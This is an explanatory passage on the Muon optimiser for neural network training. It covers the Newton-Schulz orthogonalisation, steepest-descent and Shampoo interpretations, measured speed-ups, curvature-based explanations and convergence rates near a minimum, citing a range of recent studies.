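Suppose there is no momentum yet and Γ has singular values 100 and 1. With η = 0.01, a gradient step moves W by 1 along the first pair of directions and by 0.01 along the second, while Muon moves it by 0.01 along both. Gradients in real models are uneven in this way. In a language model with 60 million parameters, *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) found a few singular values much larger than the rest, in the first and last layers and at different stages of training.

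Adam can't do the same, because it rescales individual entries rather than directions. The 2×2 gradient with 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 elsewhere also has singular values 100 and 1. Its entries are all positive, so Adam's first step changes them all by the same amount. That step is a multiple of the all-ones matrix, which has singular values 2 and 0, so it doesn't move along the weak direction. Muon's step for the same gradient is the identity matrix, which moves equally along both directions.

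### The Newton-Schulz iteration

Computing singular values exactly is slow on a GPU, so Muon approximates UVᵀ using only matrix multiplications. It divides M by its overall length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get X, and then repeats the following update five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

The product (XXᵀ)X has the same singular vectors as X, but its singular values are cubed. The last term raises them to the fifth power. Each round therefore keeps the singular vectors and changes every singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Singular values of 100 and 1 start at about 1 and 0.01 after the division.

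| Round | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The large first coefficient makes small singular values grow about 3.4-fold per round. It also keeps the values from settling at exactly 1, so they end up between about 0.7 and 1.3. Five rounds are too few to bring very small singular values into that range. One that starts at 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05.

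### Steepest descent and Shampoo

Among all steps of a fixed length, steepest descent takes the one that most reduces the first-order approximation of the loss, so the step depends on how length is measured. If length is the square root of the sum of squared entries, the step is along −Γ. If length is the largest absolute entry, the result is sign descent, which Adam resembles. *Mousse* (2026) describes Muon as the case where length is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Every singular value of the step can then equal the maximum, so the best step is along −UVᵀ.

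A step with spectral norm η changes the layer's output by at most η for any input of length 1. The step can still be long overall. For a 1024 × 1024 matrix, UVᵀ has 1,024 singular values of 1 and a length of 32, whereas a gradient with one dominant singular value, scaled to the same spectral norm, has a length of about 1. *Mousse* attributes much of Muon's fast convergence to this combination of a long step and a limit on its size in each direction.

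*An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (2025) cautions that the steepest-descent reading doesn't fully apply to Muon as people implement it. One difference is that regularised steepest descent multiplies UVᵀ by the sum of the gradient's singular values, so its steps shrink near a minimum. Muon omits this factor, so at a fixed η its steps stay the same size.

*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) shows that Shampoo gives the same update when its running averages are switched off, so that L = ΓΓᵀ and R = ΓᵀΓ come from the current gradient alone. With p = 1/4, multiplying the gradient by L^(−1/4) and R^(−1/4) divides each singular value σ by √σ twice, which leaves UVᵀ. Muon therefore has an implicit preconditioner, (MMᵀ)^(1/2), but it is computed from the current momentum, not from measured curvature.

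### Use and measured speed-up

Muon is now common in large-scale training. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash among the language models trained with it. PyTorch includes Muon as a standard optimiser, with an option to multiply the learning rate η for an A × B matrix by 0.2√max(A, B). The typical entry of UVᵀ is 1/√max(A, B), so with this option the typical entry of every update is 0.2η whatever the matrix's shape, about the same as with AdamW. Users can then reuse a learning rate they tuned for AdamW.

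Jordan and colleagues originally reported that Muon improved sample efficiency by over 30%, so it needed at least 23% less data for the same result, while adding under 3% to running time. In a 2025 scaling study, Liu and colleagues found that Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the computation, and they used it to train a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that Muon will not necessarily halve the computation in every training run, because the 52% figure depends on the study's fitted scaling law. Wen and colleagues, who tuned every optimiser separately, found much smaller gains over AdamW.

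### Less curvature along the step

In *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of Muon's advantage in the slope and curvature terms of the second-order Taylor formula. They trained a 124-million-parameter language model, tuned the learning rate separately for Adam and Muon, and compared the two at points where they had reached the same validation loss.

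The slope terms were about equal, but Adam's curvature term was larger. Wang and colleagues factored this term into the squared length of the step v and the curvature per unit of squared length, vᵀHv/‖v‖², which they call directional sharpness. The steps were about equally long, but Adam's directional sharpness was on average 1.76 times Muon's, which accounted for almost all of the difference in the curvature term.

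The benefit of a factor of 1.76 depends on how much of the slope term the curvature cancels. If it cancels half of Adam's slope term, Muon makes 1.4 times as much progress per step with the same slope term. If it cancels 80%, as it might near the edge of stability, Muon makes 2.7 times as much. The Taylor formula slightly underestimated how much Muon's steps lowered the loss, so higher-order effects may add to its advantage.

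Wang and colleagues trained a model with 9 million parameters on artificial text in which they could control how rare the rare words were. As the imbalance grew, the gap in directional sharpness between Adam and Muon widened. Adam's rose from 1.63 to 2.38, while Muon's rose only from 1.00 to 1.25, both measured relative to Muon's value on the most balanced data. This fits the earlier finding that rare tokens create large differences in curvature.

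Wang and colleagues also analysed a quadratic with a few steep modes and many flat ones. Suppose 10 modes have curvature 100 and gradient 5, and 90 modes have curvature 1 and gradient 1. Gradient descent puts most of its first step into the steep modes, so its directional sharpness is 74. Muon moves equally in all 100 modes, so its directional sharpness is 10.9. With exact line search, the first step lowers the loss by 2.3 for gradient descent and 9.0 for Muon, out of a possible 46.25. They prove that on such problems the curvature along Muon's steps is lower on average than along gradient descent's, over any number of steps. Muon also reaches a lower loss if the steep modes are few enough and the gap in curvature is wide enough.

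This is the best direct evidence that Muon's speed has to do with uneven curvature. But the theory compares Muon with gradient descent, because Adam behaved much like gradient descent on these quadratics. Adam does far better than gradient descent on real transformers, so the quadratics leave out something that matters in transformer training.

### Same condition number, different winner

A larger fall in the loss at each step doesn't always make training faster. Gonon, Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics*, built a quadratic with 99 eigenvalues of 1 and one of 1,000. At every step they compared a gradient step with an exact Muon step, each with its own best learning rate, and took whichever lowered the loss more. The Muon step won every time, yet gradient descent alone converged much faster. One-step measurements like those of Wang and colleagues therefore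 can't show on their own which method trains faster.

Gonon and colleagues also found that exact Muon with a fixed learning rate usually doesn't settle at a minimum, even on the round bowl ½‖W‖², where κ = 1. Each singular value of W moves towards zero by η per step. With η = 0.3, a singular value that starts at 1 goes to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, and then alternates between 0.1 and −0.2 forever. Coming within 0.000001 of the minimum takes a learning rate of about that size, and so about a million steps, while gradient descent with η = 1 takes one step. Even with momentum, Muon's steps have length η in every direction, so the learning rate has to shrink during training.

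One test of the role of conditioning used quadratics with seven differently shaped spectra, all with eigenvalues from 0.001 to 10, so κ was 10,000 throughout. Exact Muon and gradient descent ran for 500 steps from 100 random starting points per shape, with the best learning rate chosen for each.

Whether Muon or gradient descent reached the lower loss depended only on the shape of the spectrum. Muon won every run when most eigenvalues were small and a few were large, and when they fell off geometrically. Gradient descent won every run when the spectrum was uniform, bell-shaped or linearly decaying, and when most eigenvalues were large. With eigenvalues crowded at both ends of the spectrum, gradient descent led after 250 steps and Muon after 500. In every case, the higher loss was at least ten times the lower.

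Muon reduced the loss by a similar factor on all seven shapes, and the winner changed because gradient descent's progress varied so much. Gradient descent's progress also depended on the spectrum's shape in the mostly steep and mostly flat problems. Gonon and colleagues note that the shapes on which Muon won look like the spectra that researchers have measured in networks. The result is therefore evidence against κ as a predictor, but the whole spectrum could still explain the difference in speed.

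### Do the singular values have to be equal?

Making the singular values of Muon's update exactly equal doesn't always help, though it should if Muon worked by equalizing them. *HTMuon* compared the usual five-round approximation with an exact version that sets every singular value to 1, and the approximation reached a lower perplexity on language models with 60 and 135 million parameters. Gonon and colleagues saw mixed results on their quadratics. On the shape that suited Muon best, the approximation beat the exact version in 94% of runs after 500 steps, but on five of the seven shapes it never did.

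Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*, went further and replaced the singular values with random numbers. The resulting optimiser, Kaon, closely matched Muon on models the size of GPT-2. Another variant raises each singular value to a chosen power, and negative powers worked best. With a power of −1/3, singular values of 100 and 1 become 0.22 and 1, so the weaker direction gets the larger step. Deleting the largest singular values worked better than gradient descent but worse than Muon.

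Shumaylov and colleagues conclude that the exact shape of the update hardly matters, and that Muon does well because its step size stays close to the best one. But their results are also compatible with a looser explanation based on conditioning. Every variant that worked well kept the strongest directions from dominating the step, and random singular values produce about equal movement in strong and weak directions when averaged over many steps.

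### The shape of the Hessian at the start of training

A rough preconditioner helps only if it rescales the right groups of parameters. In many networks, each group is the weights into one unit, which form a block of the Hessian and a row of W. Muon's implicit preconditioner multiplies by (MMᵀ)^(−1/2), which generally mixes the rows. But when MMᵀ is nearly diagonal, the preconditioner approximately divides each row by its own length, which gives each unit its own learning rate.

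In *How Does Orthogonalization Adapt to the Neural Network Hessian Structure?* (2026), Deng, Goyal and colleagues studied when this happens by calculating the average of ΓΓᵀ over random initial weights for four simple models. In all four, the diagonal entries outgrew the others as the layers got wider. For example, when the task is to find a d × k matrix W such that WWᵀ equals a given target, the diagonal entries grow like k³ and the others like k². The diagonal also dominated more with width in Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Granite-4.0 models with random initial weights.

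This gives a reason why Muon's preconditioner has the right block structure, but it doesn't show that the rescaling helps. In the matrix example, the average approaches a multiple of the identity as k grows. Muon then multiplies the whole gradient by a single number, which leaves κ unchanged. The calculation also covers only the start of training, although the same group had earlier observed diagonal dominance throughout.

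### Fast along the valley, unstable near the end

Shen and colleagues followed Muon over a whole run in a model where the loss forms a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. The task is to recover a hidden matrix from random measurements, some of them dominated by strong but irrelevant directions. Along the floor, gradient descent slows as the slope flattens, while a simplified Muon without momentum moves at a constant speed.

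Muon's constant speed becomes a problem near the minimum. The largest learning rate at which a Muon step still lowers the loss is proportional to the remaining distance, so when the distance is 100 times smaller, the learning rate must be too. For gradient descent, the limit depends only on the curvature. Muon's shrinking limit is the same effect as the endless alternation on the round bowl, and Shen and colleagues show that it persists with momentum if the momentum points mostly along the valley floor.

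Shen and colleagues then trained a language model with 250 million parameters for 20,000 steps. Runs that used Muon at a constant learning rate and switched to AdamW after 16,000 to 19,000 steps ended with a lower validation loss than runs that used Muon throughout, with a constant learning rate or either of two decaying schedules. They call the evidence preliminary. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser. A run that kept Muon and cut its learning rate sharply at the same step would be a closer comparison.

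### What happens close to a minimum

Beretti, Dereich and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal higher order convergence rates for the MUON optimizer*, worked out how fast five optimisers converge once they are close to a minimum. They assume exact gradients, a Hessian whose eigenvalues are all positive at the minimum, and a suitable learning rate. The error then shrinks in the long run by these factors per step:

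| Optimisers | Error factor per step | Steps for a millionfold cut at κ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, RMSprop | (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) | 69,078 |
| Momentum, Adam, Muon | (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) | 691 |

The second factor is Polyak's rate for heavy-ball momentum, and the momentum settings are also his. The step counts ignore transients. Beretti and colleagues also prove that neither factor can be improved for these optimisers. For any smaller factor, there is a loss with the same κ on which the method does not achieve it. So RMSprop's rescaling gives no speedup over gradient descent here, and Muon's rescaling gives none over momentum.

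The reason is the small constants that prevent division by zero. RMSprop divides each parameter's gradient by √v + ε. As the gradient vanishes, √v becomes much smaller than ε, so the divisor is practically ε for every parameter and the update becomes gradient descent with learning rate η/ε.

Muon divides M by its length plus a small constant δ. Close to the minimum, the length is negligible next to δ, so X starts out as M/δ, which is tiny. The cubic and fifth-power terms are then negligible, and each Newton-Schulz round multiplies X by 3.4445. After five rounds the update is about (485/δ)M. This is the momentum step with a different learning rate, so κ does not change.

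This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict Gonon and colleagues, who studied the exact polar factor with no δ. But the theorem requires an extremely small learning rate, close to δ/(485√(λminλmax)), which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ if δ = 10⁻⁷ and the square root is 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, the linear approximation is unstable by a factor of millions, so the parameters would leave this region and go back to jumping around the minimum.

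Real training is unlikely to enter this region, because noise from small batches keeps M far larger than δ and language-model runs stop long before the gradient vanishes. Whatever makes Muon faster than momentum or Adam in practice must therefore act earlier, while the singular values of M are still large enough for the normalisation to equalise them. Wang and colleagues measured the lower curvature along Muon's steps in this earlier phase.
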